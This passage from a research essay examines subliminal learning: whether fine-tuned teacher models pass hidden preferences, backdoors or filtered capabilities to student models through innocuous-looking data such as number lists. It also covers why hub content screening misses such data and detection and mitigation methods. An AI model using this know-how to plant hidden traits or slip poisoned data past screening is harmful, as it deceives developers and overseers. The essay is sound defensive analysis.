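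But copying takes information too, and sampled text can hold only so much of it. If a teacher gave every token in a number list exactly the same probability as the base does, nobody could tell its lists from the base's, and they would contain nothing about what it had learned. More generally, let T(v) and B(v) be the probabilities that the teacher and the base give to token v. A dataset of N sampled tokens contains at most

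N × average of Σ T(v) log₂(T(v)/B(v))

bits of information about how the teacher differs from the base. The sum runs over the vocabulary and the average over positions in the text. If the probabilities typically differ by a small fraction ε, this comes to about Nε²/(2 ln 2).

In the earlier example, learning about metallurgy moved the probability of "654" from 7.8% to 8%, a relative increase of about 2.5%. If that were typical, each token would carry at most 0.00045 bits, and a million tokens at most about 450 bits. Picking the right answer from 1,000 possibilities takes about ten bits, so a million tokens could convey no more than 45 such facts, even if the whole signal concerned facts and the student used all of it. Conveying 10,000 facts would take at least about 220 million tokens.

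The result is very sensitive to ε. With changes of 25%, roughly 2 million tokens might be enough for 10,000 facts, while with changes of 0.25% the minimum would be over 20 billion. None of the experiments described here measured ε for a teacher that had learned a large body of facts. Facts that the base model has already partly learned would need fewer bits. The limit doesn't apply to probability training, because a single exact probability can carry far more information than a sampled token. This is why the students in the random-label experiments could learn so much from so few examples.

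Much of the evidence for the reply also concerns preferences, which Blank and colleagues found to pass from teacher to student largely as one vector. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, a student acquired much of its teacher's preference by matching the teacher's internal activity in only a few randomly chosen dimensions. A student that copies only the largest part of the teacher's shift may miss most of the facts.

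The retraining argument therefore does not prove that facts cannot pass through unrelated data, because it does not address copying. Copying has worked for memorised facts when students had the teacher's probabilities on closely related inputs. This shows only that facts might also pass through sampled text on an unrelated subject. The GPQA result is the most direct evidence here that they can, and with number lists that result amounts to three questions.

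## Which other fine-tunes would absorb it

The third premise is that other people's fine-tunes would absorb the capability, even though those people might start from different weights and would choose their own settings and extra data.

### Models with a different base

A different base model blocks most of the effect. Cloud and colleagues found that a liking for owls passed between copies of one model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for letter counting. They trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Nvidia, on everyday answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting. Nemotron then counted correctly 9.5% of the time, against 9.8% before this training and 9.3% for a control trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. Training Nemotron directly on counting questions raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was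 able to learn the task.

Preferences can transfer between different base models, but only weakly. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen students and a Llama student on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward. The Qwen students named it in 57% to 80% of answers after training.

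Tang and colleagues examined which similarities between models matter, mainly using Pythia, a family of small models whose developers published several versions made in slightly different ways. Two versions can share the random weights they had before pretraining, the order in which they saw the training text, both or neither. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them write number lists, and trained each student on 10,000 lists. They then measured how likely each student was to continue a phrase such as "My favorite animal is the" with its teacher's animal.

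They trained thousands of students with many different settings. In most pairings of unlike models, the typical student gained little or nothing, so an average would have hidden the cases in which a preference did pass. They compared each student with control students, which had trained on lists from a teacher with no added preference. A run counted as a success if its student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student for the same pair of models did. The gain in a successful run is the student's probability minus that of the control with the same settings.

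| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain among successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |
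| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |

Even the weaker rows have more successes than chance would produce. Among Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order, 5,010 of 26,879 runs succeeded. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels of students and controls, 95% of trials gave at most 586 successes. So a preference can pass between models with different starting weights and data order, which the theorem of Cloud and colleagues does not predict.

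The gains are still small, and the medians overstate them because they leave out unsuccessful runs. In that same row, four runs in five were unsuccessful. The rows are also not perfectly comparable, because some cover four animals and others only one. For dogs alone, the median gain was 49.0 points with the same Pythia model and 5.6 points with different starting weights and data order. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. A user would probably notice this damage and discard the model.

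Part of the preference may have passed between these small models through a very simple signal, the frequency of certain numbers. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that reproduced only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo, the figure was 5% to 36%. If a slight excess of certain numbers is enough to suggest dogs, a different model might pick up the association too. It is harder to see how number frequencies could teach an unrelated model to count letters, and the Nemotron result provides no evidence that everyday answers can.

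Sharing a base model mattered less when students were trained on the teacher's probabilities. Animal preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and students that shared their teacher's base had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities included those for the animals' names, even though the text mentioned no animals. When the researchers hid the names' probabilities from a student of a different size, almost none of the preference passed. A dataset published without probabilities could not transmit preferences this way.

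For skills, then, the evidence suggests that the risk is to people who fine-tune the teacher's base model. That is a large group if the base is popular, but someone who trains a different developer's model on the dataset has little reason to expect it to pick up a hidden skill.

### Copies that somebody has already changed

In the experiments, the student is usually an untouched copy of the model the teacher came from. On a model hub, a student that shares the teacher's base has often been fine-tuned since, for example on legal drafting or Portuguese. The capability would spread to many more models if these altered copies also absorbed it.

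There is a theoretical reason to think that lightly altered copies would. Suppose earlier fine-tuning has moved the student's weights by s, while the teacher's training moved its own by Δ. Under the approximation behind the theorem, the student's first step on the carrier data is

step ≈ η E[JᵀJ] (Δ − s).

An untouched copy would take the same step without the −s. The altered copy therefore moves towards the teacher as the untouched one does, but it also moves back towards the base, losing some of its earlier training wherever that training affects the carrier outputs. If the two kinds of training affect those outputs in unrelated ways, the earlier training should hardly hinder the transfer at first. But the approximation requires both shifts to be small. A heavily retrained model may respond to changes in its weights quite differently from the base, and the formula is of little use in that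 case.

Pretraining provides some indirect evidence. Tang and colleagues took 13 saved versions of the same Pythia model, from between 75,000 and 143,000 steps of pretraining, and tried every combination of teacher and student. Preferences passed between versions tens of thousands of steps apart. Lists from teachers built on the 85,000-step version even gave later versions a stronger preference than they gave the 85,000-step version itself. How much passed depended mostly on how well the teacher's version passed on preferences and how well the student's version acquired them, and less on how close together the two were. This suggests that preferences can pass between two models on the same training path without their weights matching exactly. But more pretraining on general text is a different kind of change from specialising in law, and a favourite animal is much simpler to acquire than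 a skill.

Blank and colleagues compared OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, two chat models that the Allen Institute for AI developed from the same pretrained model. Instruct answers directly, while Think reasons at length first. The researchers computed steering vectors from each model for traits such as an animal preference or an emotion. For each vector, they gave the other model the same trait, had it write text, and measured whether adding the vector made that text easier to predict. It did in every combination, including when the text was a list of numbers. In their earlier comparison of OLMo with Qwen, by contrast, OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

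This suggests that two different fine-tunes of a model can both still at least partly read the hidden signal of a trait. It doesn't show that either fine-tune would acquire the trait, because the researchers never trained one on the other's output.

In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed animal preferences to each other when one was trained as the other's student, but the other pairs of different OpenAI models did not. The researchers attributed this to the two models probably having started from the same checkpoint. If that is right, a preference could pass between them despite whatever separate training OpenAI had given each one. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights, though, so they cannot tell how much the two models' weights differed.

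None of these studies tests the case the scenario depends on. A direct test would take a teacher with a new skill, collect its output on something unrelated, and train a copy of the base that had already been fine-tuned for another purpose on that output. The student would then need to be tested again after further training, since its owner might go on to train it on other data. Even continued training on the same data sometimes weakens what a student has picked up. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), fully fine-tuned students began answering in German when trained on number lists that contained no German, but most had stopped by the later passes through the data.

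### LoRA, full fine-tuning and the amount of data

Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that the effect was fragile and depended on a particular way of training. They fine-tuned Qwen students on 10,000 number lists, varying the rank of the LoRA add-on. Animal preferences passed most strongly at middling ranks and more weakly at lower and higher ones, a pattern they called an inverted U. A liking for cats passed best at rank 8, and a liking for eagles, owls or wolves at rank 64. A liking for dolphins never passed, and full fine-tuning passed on none of the preferences.

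Feng and colleagues showed in November 2026 that the inverted U came from using the same learning rate, the setting for how far each training step moves the weights, at every rank. They reproduced the pattern with a shared learning rate, but when they chose the rate separately for each rank, the pattern disappeared and the preference weakened as the rank rose from 1 to 256. This held for all four animals they tried, including dolphins. If the inverted U had held up, it would have protected everyone who uses full fine-tuning and many people who use LoRA, depending on the rank.

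The number of different examples mattered as much as the rank. With 10,000 lists, a rank-8 student named the cat in 62% of its answers, and a rank-128 student never did. With 25,800 lists, full fine-tuning still had almost no effect. With 500,000 lists, the preference passed strongly to the student at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Preferences for other animals took more data to pass on. Under full fine-tuning, a preference for dogs passed only once the dataset reached a million lists, and a student trained on that many lists named the owl 86% of the time.

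Repeating a small dataset was a poor substitute for using a larger one. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 lists for 40 passes. The students memorised the lists within a few passes, and their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but the higher-rank students never reached the level produced by two passes over 25,800 different lists. This fits the view that sampling noise is the main obstacle. It also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred different texts were enough when students had access to the teacher's probabilities.

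Another explanation, from Feng and colleagues, is that a preference is a simple change to a model, so anything that keeps the student's changes simple makes it more likely to learn the preference than to memorise individual lists. These include low rank, many different examples, and penalties on large weight changes, which are commonly used to prevent overfitting. In one case, adding such a penalty took a student from never naming the cat to naming it about 80% of the time, although users might expect the penalty to limit side effects.

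Most of these figures are best cases, because Feng and colleagues chose each learning rate to maximize the preference. Someone adapting a model would more likely choose the rate that gives the best predictions on held-out examples. When the researchers did this, the preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, mostly at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank.

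Whether a preference transfers under full fine-tuning also depends on how the teacher acquired it. Nief and colleagues gave the teacher its preference with a system prompt, as Feng and colleagues did in most of their experiments. When Feng and colleagues used a steering vector instead, fully fine-tuned students acquired the preference from only 10,000 lists, though less strongly than LoRA students did for two of the three animals. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers, as someone teaching a model a missing subject would have to. They found that preferences passed to fully fine-tuned students when the model was a Pythia with 160 million parameters.

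The evidence supports only a narrower version of the claim by Nief and colleagues. After full fine-tuning on a few tens of thousands of number lists, a student seems to pick up almost none of a preference that came from a system prompt. However, the effect can occur without LoRA, and a user who fully fine-tunes a model on a very large dataset isn't protected from it.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns preferences. In the main exception, Feng and colleagues repeated the letter-counting test with an older, smaller Qwen model. The untrained model answered 10% of the questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, and the teacher answered 93%. As in the original experiment, students trained on the text of 11,000 everyday answers. Students with LoRA ranks from 1 to 128 all improved over the controls by about the same amount, and fully fine-tuned students improved by about half as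 much.

This result matters more for the scenario than the results with cats, because a skill passed from teacher to student under full fine-tuning, with ordinary text and a dataset of ordinary size. Full fine-tuning had seemed to protect against the transfer of preferences, but here it gave only partial protection. This model also started out much worse at counting than the one Dubiński and colleagues used, so its students had less existing ability to build on. However, a model can come close to the right count without hitting it exactly, so a score near chance does not prove that it lacked the skill entirely. The experiment also used only one teacher.

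The French backdoor behaved differently when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with probability training. It passed to students best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all under full fine-tuning, even though the fully fine-tuned students matched the teacher's probabilities as closely as the others. They suggest that each trait needs a certain number of independent changes to the weights, so a student can't hold the trait at a lower rank and has room to fit the data in other ways at a much higher one. One or two changes to each weight matrix account for most of a liking for cats, whereas the backdoor seems to need about three. In the small digit-reading network, accuracy kept rising with rank until about 16.

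If this is right, a body of factual knowledge would presumably need a great many changes, and the low ranks that suit preferences might be too small to hold it. Higher ranks could hold it, but they need more data to pass on even a preference. These experiments did not test factual knowledge, and a pattern found with cats, French and digits may not extend to it.

### System prompts and resistant models

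The other half of Nief and colleagues' case concerns the system prompt, and the correction does not affect it. Qwen's default prompt describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Students trained with this prompt mostly showed the teacher's preference only when tested with it too. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the default prompt, 19.9% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, and 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

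The researchers traced this dependence to particular words. A LoRA add-on normally acts on every token the model processes. The student kept most of its preference for cats or eagles when they switched the add-on off everywhere except at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and largely lost it when they switched the add-on off only at that word. The student had apparently tied the preference to something present in every training example, much as a backdoor depends on its trigger.

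Feng and colleagues used the default system prompt in both training and testing, so their strong results do not contradict this. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and never changes the system prompt would be in the same position. A company that trains with the default prompt and then deploys the model with its own might see much less of the trait. But the trait could come back for any user who restored the default, so the company's tests with its own prompt might miss it.

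It is unknown whether a skill depends on the system prompt in this way. The closest evidence again comes from the French backdoor, though that test changed the user's question rather than the system prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues used a different wording around the woman's name, the students still answered in French 17.3% of the time, compared with 23.5% for the wording the teachers had trained on.

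Some models seem to resist the effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that their Ministral students acquired almost nothing. They suspect the reason might be how the developer trained the model after pretraining, its chat format, or how fine-tuning proceeds. They argue that the vulnerability may be avoidable if someone can identify what makes Ministral different.

However, a model that does not acquire a trait under one training method may still acquire it under another. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found number lists from which they could recover the teacher's preference even though a student trained on those lists had not acquired it. When they changed how the student trained, models acquired preferences they had shown no sign of under the standard method. A developer who tested a dataset on one student and saw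 no change therefore could not conclude that it would be harmless to somebody with a different set-up.

### Mixing in other data

People who adapt a model rarely train it on a single downloaded dataset. They may add their own documents, a general instruction dataset or several other downloads, so the suspect data could be a small part of the training data.

For ordinary preferences, such dilution weakens the effect considerably. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which replacing a quarter of the data with an unbiased teacher's output almost ended the transfer. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern with everyday answers from a teacher that favoured Ronald Reagan. They kept the questions fixed and replaced some of the teacher's answers with clean ones. The more they replaced, the less often the student named Reagan as its favourite president, whatever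 the LoRA rank. When only a small share of the teacher's answers remained, the student named him no more often than an untrained model did.

Replacing data in this way reduces both the number of suspect examples and their share of the training data. Someone who adds a downloaded dataset to their own documents keeps all its examples, so their model might absorb more than these results suggest. To separate the two effects for a skill, researchers would have to hold the number of carrier examples constant while adding increasing amounts of unrelated material. The studies cited here did not do that for letter counting or any other skill.

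Clarke and colleagues did hold the number constant for dispositions, and found an exception to the general pattern. When a trait is tied to a particular cue in the prompt, adding clean data that closely resembles the carrier data can strengthen the trait. Unrelated data did not have this effect in their number-list experiment. The students showed none of the trait when general instructions replaced all the clean lists. Replacing half of the clean lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on which model had written the answers to the instructions.

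A typical user's own documents would be unrelated to the carrier data, so mixing them in would more likely weaken a hidden trait than strengthen it. Because of the exception, though, it is still unsafe to assume that a small share of carrier data is always harmless. What a student learns from one dataset can depend on the rest of the mixture, and a dataset's publisher cannot know what others will combine it with.

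### Copies of copies

A student model that acquired the capability might also pass it on. Its owner could use the student to write a new dataset, which other people could then use to train their own models.

If each pass keeps the same share r of the teacher's gain, the share left after k passes is rᵏ. In the letter-counting experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, the student kept about 24% of the gain with ordinary LoRA and about 48% with LoRA restricted to the attention layers. The table applies those rates to the accuracies they measured, starting from the untrained model's 27.3%. Only the first row contains measured results.

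| Passes | Gain kept at 24% per pass | Accuracy | Gain kept at 48% per pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 44% | 48% | 60% |
| 2 | 6% | 31% | 23% | 43% |
| 3 | 1% | 28% | 11% | 35% |

At the ordinary rate, the second student would score about four points higher than the untrained model, and the third would be hard to distinguish from the untrained model. A capability that faded this quickly could not spread far through a chain of models each trained on the previous one's output.

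The constant rate is an assumption, and none of the studies cited here tested repeated transfer of a skill. The real rate could fall with each pass. A student with a quarter of its teacher's gain has probably moved less far from the base model, so its output would differ less from the base's. The information in sampled text grows roughly with the square of that difference, so if the difference were a quarter as large, each token would carry about a sixteenth as much information. The next student would need about 16 times as much data to learn equally well.

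The rate could also rise after the first pass. That pass favours the parts of the teacher's shift that show most clearly in the carrier data and loses much of the rest, so what the student keeps should be easier to pass on, at least through the same kind of data. In an extreme case, the first pass might lose three quarters of the gain and the second almost none of what remains. An experiment with three generations and a control at each one could determine how the rate changes for letter counting.

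The scenario does not need long chains, because one popular dataset could reach thousands of fine-tunes directly, each only one step from the original teacher. The capability can also spread through a student's weights. Someone who downloads that student and fine-tunes it for another purpose starts with everything it absorbed and loses only what the new training erases.

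## What content screening misses and what other checks could find

The fourth premise is that content screening would let the dataset through. A capability cannot spread this way if the hub that hosts the dataset, or a developer who inspects it, stops it before people train on it.

### What model hubs check today

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time a user submits a change, according to its documentation page *Malware Scanning*. The scans mainly look for threats to the computer that opens the file. Hugging Face lists three scans of its own, which look for known malware, leaked passwords and access keys, and malicious code in pickle files, a storage format that can run a program when opened. Since October 2025 the site has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a malware-checking service, for both datasets and models. A list of numbers would pass all of these scans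 because it contains no program or password.

The site also has rules about content. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record from an archive of companies' policies, says users must minimise the risk that their uploads could help generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The policy also bans illegal content and lets Hugging Face moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. Hugging Face could therefore remove a dataset that spread hazardous biology. But these documents don't mention an automatic check for hazardous knowledge, so we can't assume that one exists.

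Enforcement seems to depend heavily on people noticing problems. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion about it. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), uploaders are solely responsible for what they post, and others download it at their own risk. Even openly labelled material can stay up for a long time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags advertised that their safeguards had been removed. The site took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

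GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* says that the site, where people also share data, judges AI projects in context, including how their owners configure and market them. This can catch a tool whose description makes its purpose plain, but it would not help with lists of numbers that someone described simply as that.

### Why reading the text is not enough

A content screen gives a text the same result whichever model will be trained on it, but the effect of that training depends on the model. Training on the same number lists gave Qwen students a strong preference for cats and a Llama student almost none, so any single label for the lists would be wrong for at least one of the models.

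The difference between a teacher's output and the base's is also too small to see in any one example. In the earlier metallurgy illustration, each token carried at most about 0.00045 bits of evidence, so it would take some 22,000 tokens on average for the evidence to favour the teacher over the base by 1,000 to 1. A dataset of 10,000 lists has perhaps 20 times as many tokens, so the dataset as a whole could be distinguishable from the base's output. But that calculation applies only to a checker who has both models, and the dataset's publisher would keep the teacher private.

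Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured this evidence directly. For each answer r to a request p, they calculated

G = log P(r | p, trait prompt) − log P(r | p, neutral prompt),

using an average over several neutral prompts for the last term. G is positive if the answer is more likely from a model with the trait. Averaged over everything a teacher with that trait writes, G cannot be negative, but it often is for individual answers.

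They then checked whether G predicted the effect of training on an answer. For single answers, G's correlation with the student's movement towards the trait was 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the answers into ten groups by G and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. So deleting individual suspicious examples is unreliable, but scoring large groups can work if the checker knows which trait to look for.

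Some data contain faint cues that a person could in principle notice. Everyday answers might praise one politician a little too warmly, or choose examples from one field too often, without stating the preference. A 2026 poisoning study found that preferences survived defences applied to the data, and later analysts traced this to such cues.

Whether a dataset contains readable cues affects which models are at risk and what a screen can achieve. Any model might learn from a readable cue, whatever its base, but a better reader might find and remove it. Number lists have no such cues, and their effect seems to depend mostly on a shared base. Spreading hazardous capabilities through innocuous-looking data would probably require data without readable cues, because a slight slant can suggest a preference but can't supply a thousand technical facts. Keyword lists and classifiers are designed to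 catch text that states such facts openly.

The fourth premise looks sound if it refers only to reading this kind of data. Dubiński and colleagues removed everything related to letter counting from their teacher's answers, and the student still learned the skill. Other checks use the base model or the student's weights or answers.

### Recovering the trait from the data

Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that looks for a hidden trait without being told what it is. It relies on the trait having come from a system prompt, as it did for most teachers in these experiments. On average, the base model predicts the teacher's answers best when given the original prompt. A checker can therefore search for the prompt that best predicts the data and read it to identify the trait.

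Searching through sentences directly is very hard, so SALVE begins with a soft prompt, a list of 128 vectors that stands in for the words of a system prompt. It adjusts the vectors until the base model, whose weights stay fixed, predicts the dataset as well as possible. It then has the same model put the soft prompt into words, one sentence at a time. Each round produces 64 candidate texts. SALVE tries each as the system prompt, keeps the four that help the model best predict a sample of the data, and extends those in the next round.

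Hu and colleagues tested prompt recovery on number lists from Qwen teachers instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with 10,000 lists per animal. The recovered prompt included the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. On average, the recovered prompts made the model name the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original instructions and 5% for Qwen's default prompt. Seven conventional search methods were each run 20 times, and none produced a prompt that included the right animal. One of these methods had GPT-5.4-mini read examples and propose prompts, and its failure suggests that even a capable model can't identify the animal by reading the numbers alone.

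SALVE also worked on a real dataset of preferred and rejected answers, using subsets selected to make student models sycophantic or malicious. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that usually let an automated auditor identify the trait. Randomly chosen subsets almost always led to generic prompts.

It is less clear what SALVE would find if the teacher had a new capability, and nobody has reported testing this. No prompt brought an untrained model close to the letter-counting student's accuracy, so there may be no sentence that explains such a teacher's output well. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt is much less expressive than fine-tuning and may capture only a dataset's most prominent effects. They also found that the recovered text can contain invented details. Still, a screener does not need the facts themselves. If SALVE recovered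 a prompt describing an immunology expert from a dataset of number lists, that would be a good reason to investigate.

### Reading the trait from the student's weights

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* introduced a check that needs no access to the dataset. The weight lens examines the changes that LoRA made to a student. If a student has learned to favour owls, those changes should push its internal activity towards whatever represents "owl" in the base model. For each word w in a long list, the researchers found a direction τ that represents the word and calculated

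s(w) = Σ ‖τᵀΔW‖²,

where ΔW is the change to a weight matrix and the sum covers the matrices that write to the model's main stream of activations. The word with the highest score is the lens's guess.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, researchers trained 30 students on number lists from teachers that each favoured one of three animals or one of three colours. The lens ranked the trait first among 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For most of the other six, the top word was closely related to the trait, such as "kitten" for a cat student. The lens also separated students with a trait from students of neutral teachers almost perfectly. Asking the students was less informative. Among 30 possible answers, the lens ranked the right one first for 25 students, while comparing the probabilities the students gave each answer did so for at most 17.

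These students had trained only on numbers, so the hidden trait was the only subject to find in their weights. If a student were fine-tuned on legal documents, the lens would presumably rank "contract" and "plaintiff" highly, and a weaker hidden subject might be hard to spot below them. The traits were also simple concepts with names. A body of technical knowledge might show up through its vocabulary, but the student might have learned only to use the words.

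Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare several student models instead of examining one. Their method, STIFLE, requires several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. The checker fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. Every copy should pick up the teacher's hidden trait to about the same extent, while the abilities needed for arithmetic or summarising should vary between copies. STIFLE therefore looks for the direction in which the weights moved most consistently across the copies.

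Suppose three students moved 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 units in one direction, and 2, 10 and 6 units in another. The second movement is six times as large on average, so averaging the students' changes would mostly reveal the second direction. STIFLE in effect divides the average movement in each direction by its variance across students, which gives 50 for the consistent direction and about 0.56 for the erratic one.

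Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen students with animal preferences, using ten kinds of carrier data, including numbers, mineral names and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine students and removed it from the tenth. In the cases they tested, some amount of removal eliminated the preference without harming the student's performance on its task. When they instead amplified the direction strongly, the model began to mention its animal in answers to unrelated questions. An investigator could thus identify the trait without guessing it beforehand.

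STIFLE always produces a direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so somebody has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues also designed it to preserve capabilities, by which they mean abilities that the datasets exercise to different degrees. A hidden capability that none of the tasks used might instead appear equally in every student, as a trait would. But a large body of facts probably involves many directions and STIFLE returns only one, so exaggerating that direction might produce gibberish rather than a recognisable subject.

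### Protection during training

A developer could also try to prevent the transfer without first detecting it. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose liminal training, which penalises a student for drifting from the base early on. At each step, the training program reduces

ordinary error + w × (difference between the student's and the base's probabilities).

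The weight w is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The formula does not refer to any particular trait.

The researchers tested liminal training on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each student's average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal over the course of training. Ordinary fine-tuning on number lists raised this average 3.0 percentage points above the base model's, and liminal training cut the increase to 0.2. When the data were step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, the increase fell from 3.32 points to 0.85. Liminal training still raised the students' mathematics scores by 22.2 points, nearly as much as the 23.0 points from ordinary fine-tuning. Results varied by model. Llama's mathematics accuracy was 7.3 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma still acquired almost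 a third of the usual preference. Liminal training also reduced a tendency to answer in French.

The approximation behind Cloud and colleagues' theorem suggests why an early penalty might help. While w is 1, the pulls towards the teacher and the base balance halfway between them, for both prominent and faint parts of the teacher's shift. As the penalty fades, the prominent parts quickly cover the remaining distance, but the faint parts don't have enough time. If this is right, the penalty should weaken a capability that barely shows in the carrier data more than it weakens the skill the data openly teach. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not test a hidden skill, so this is only a prediction.

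Preferences sometimes rose and fell during training, so a test of the final version of the model could miss a trait that an earlier version had. This matters if someone later releases the earlier version.

Liu and colleagues' protection is more targeted. It measures how far the student has moved towards a particular trait and penalises movement outside a permitted range. When tested on a trait of giving malicious answers, it reduced the rate of such answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The developer has to know the trait in advance to set up the measurement.

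| Method | What it needs | Must the trait be known? | What researchers tried it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | The dataset and a base model | No | Animal preferences, sycophancy, malice |
| Weight lens | The base, the student's weight changes and a word list | No | Preferences for animals, colours, patterns and art styles |
| STIFLE | Several datasets from one teacher, and its base | No | Animal preferences |
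| Liminal training | Control over training | No | Animal preferences, answering in French |
| Liu and colleagues' penalty | Control over training | Yes | Animal preferences, malicious answers |

The weight lens and STIFLE have been tried only on preferences, and the other three only on dispositions. Their success is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they would find or block a skill, let alone factual knowledge.

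### Testing the finished model

Capabilities are easier to detect than dispositions in this scenario because a user can find out which subject the developer deliberately filtered out of the model. An unknown disposition could be any of countless odd habits, too many to test for. To check for the filtered capability, the user can ask the model proxy questions, such as those from *Deep Ignorance*, before and after fine-tuning and compare the scores. This test works however the model acquired the capability, and the user doesn't need a theory of how data carries hidden signals.

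A capability strong enough to matter should show up in such a test. On the 1,076 harder proxy questions, the strictly filtered model scored 12 points below the unfiltered one. If two models' right answers are unrelated, chance typically moves the difference between their scores by about 1.8 points, so a fine-tune that had gained all 12 points would stand out. Even then, it would have only modest knowledge, and a model that gave real help with a hazardous subject would presumably score much higher.

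Weaker gains are harder to detect. A gain of three points, a quarter of that gap, is less than twice the typical effect of chance. A tester would need more than 3,000 questions to detect it four times out of five at the usual 5% significance threshold. The comparison becomes more sensitive if the two models tend to get the same questions right, as a fine-tune and its base often would. Testing several students trained on the same dataset would also help.

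A higher score doesn't prove hidden knowledge either, because the student may just have become better at multiple-choice tests, as the experiments with exam questions showed. To check for this, the tester should include questions on an unrelated subject and compare the model with one fine-tuned on similar data from the unmodified base. A low score can also mislead if the capability appears only with certain prompts. Since some students showed a preference mainly under the system prompt they had trained with, it would be sensible to test with both that prompt and the one the product will use.

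The more serious objection is that few small developers would run these tests. Someone adapting a model to draft contracts has no obvious reason to ask it about virology, and may not know that the model's original developer filtered anything. Large companies that already test their models for dangerous knowledge are more likely to notice a change, but the scenario depends on the many people who don't run such tests.

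A hub or an independent researcher could run the test for everyone by training a student on a popular dataset and publishing a warning if the student gains a hazardous capability. Testing every public dataset with every common base would be a large undertaking, but checking the most downloaded ones with a few popular filtered models seems feasible. Finding nothing would be only partly reassuring, because training choices affect what a student absorbs. It would be much more informative to find a hazardous capability, and one such finding could alert everyone who uses the dataset.

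So the test is weakest for small gains, which are also the least useful to anyone. Small gains could still matter if they accumulated, for example if a model's owner trained it on several datasets from the same teacher. To detect this, the owner would need to compare the latest version with the original base model rather than with the version before the last round of training.

### Records of which model wrote the data

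A simpler precaution is to check where a dataset came from. The letter-counting skill passed between copies of one Qwen model but not from Qwen to Nemotron. If a dataset's description named the model that generated it, a developer could avoid training on output from an unknown fine-tune of the same base. Data from a model with a different base would be safer in this respect, though readable cues in the data could still have an effect.

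A useful record would have to identify the exact weights, including any fine-tuning. "Generated by Qwen" would not distinguish the original model from a copy that someone had fine-tuned on a missing subject. A better record would give the model's name and version, the system prompt, the settings and the requests. Someone else could then generate a fresh sample from the named model and check whether its statistics matched those of the published data. This might expose a false record if the actual teacher differed enough from the named model, but detecting a very small difference would take a great deal of text.

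Records of this kind depend on honesty. Hugging Face's 2022 terms forbid misleading content, but that would hardly deter someone trying to spread a hazardous capability. A digital signature can show which account uploaded a file, but not which model wrote it. Records can also easily get lost when people mix and rename datasets. Missing records would at least give careful developers a reason to choose another dataset, and records shared between datasets would show which ones came from the same teacher, as STIFLE requires.

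Provenance would be most useful after somebody found a problem. If developers listed the datasets they trained on, a hub could trace other affected models and warn the people who had downloaded them. It could also delete the original dataset, but it could not recall copies on other people's computers or remove what their models had already learned.

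## What the route would add to simpler ones

Someone who wants a capability that a developer filtered out of a model has easier options than training on a stranger's number lists. They could download an unfiltered open-weight model, or use a copy of the filtered model that somebody has retrained. They could also give the filtered model documents on the missing subject with each question. The fifth premise holds only if the dataset does something that these options can't.

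### How the routes compare

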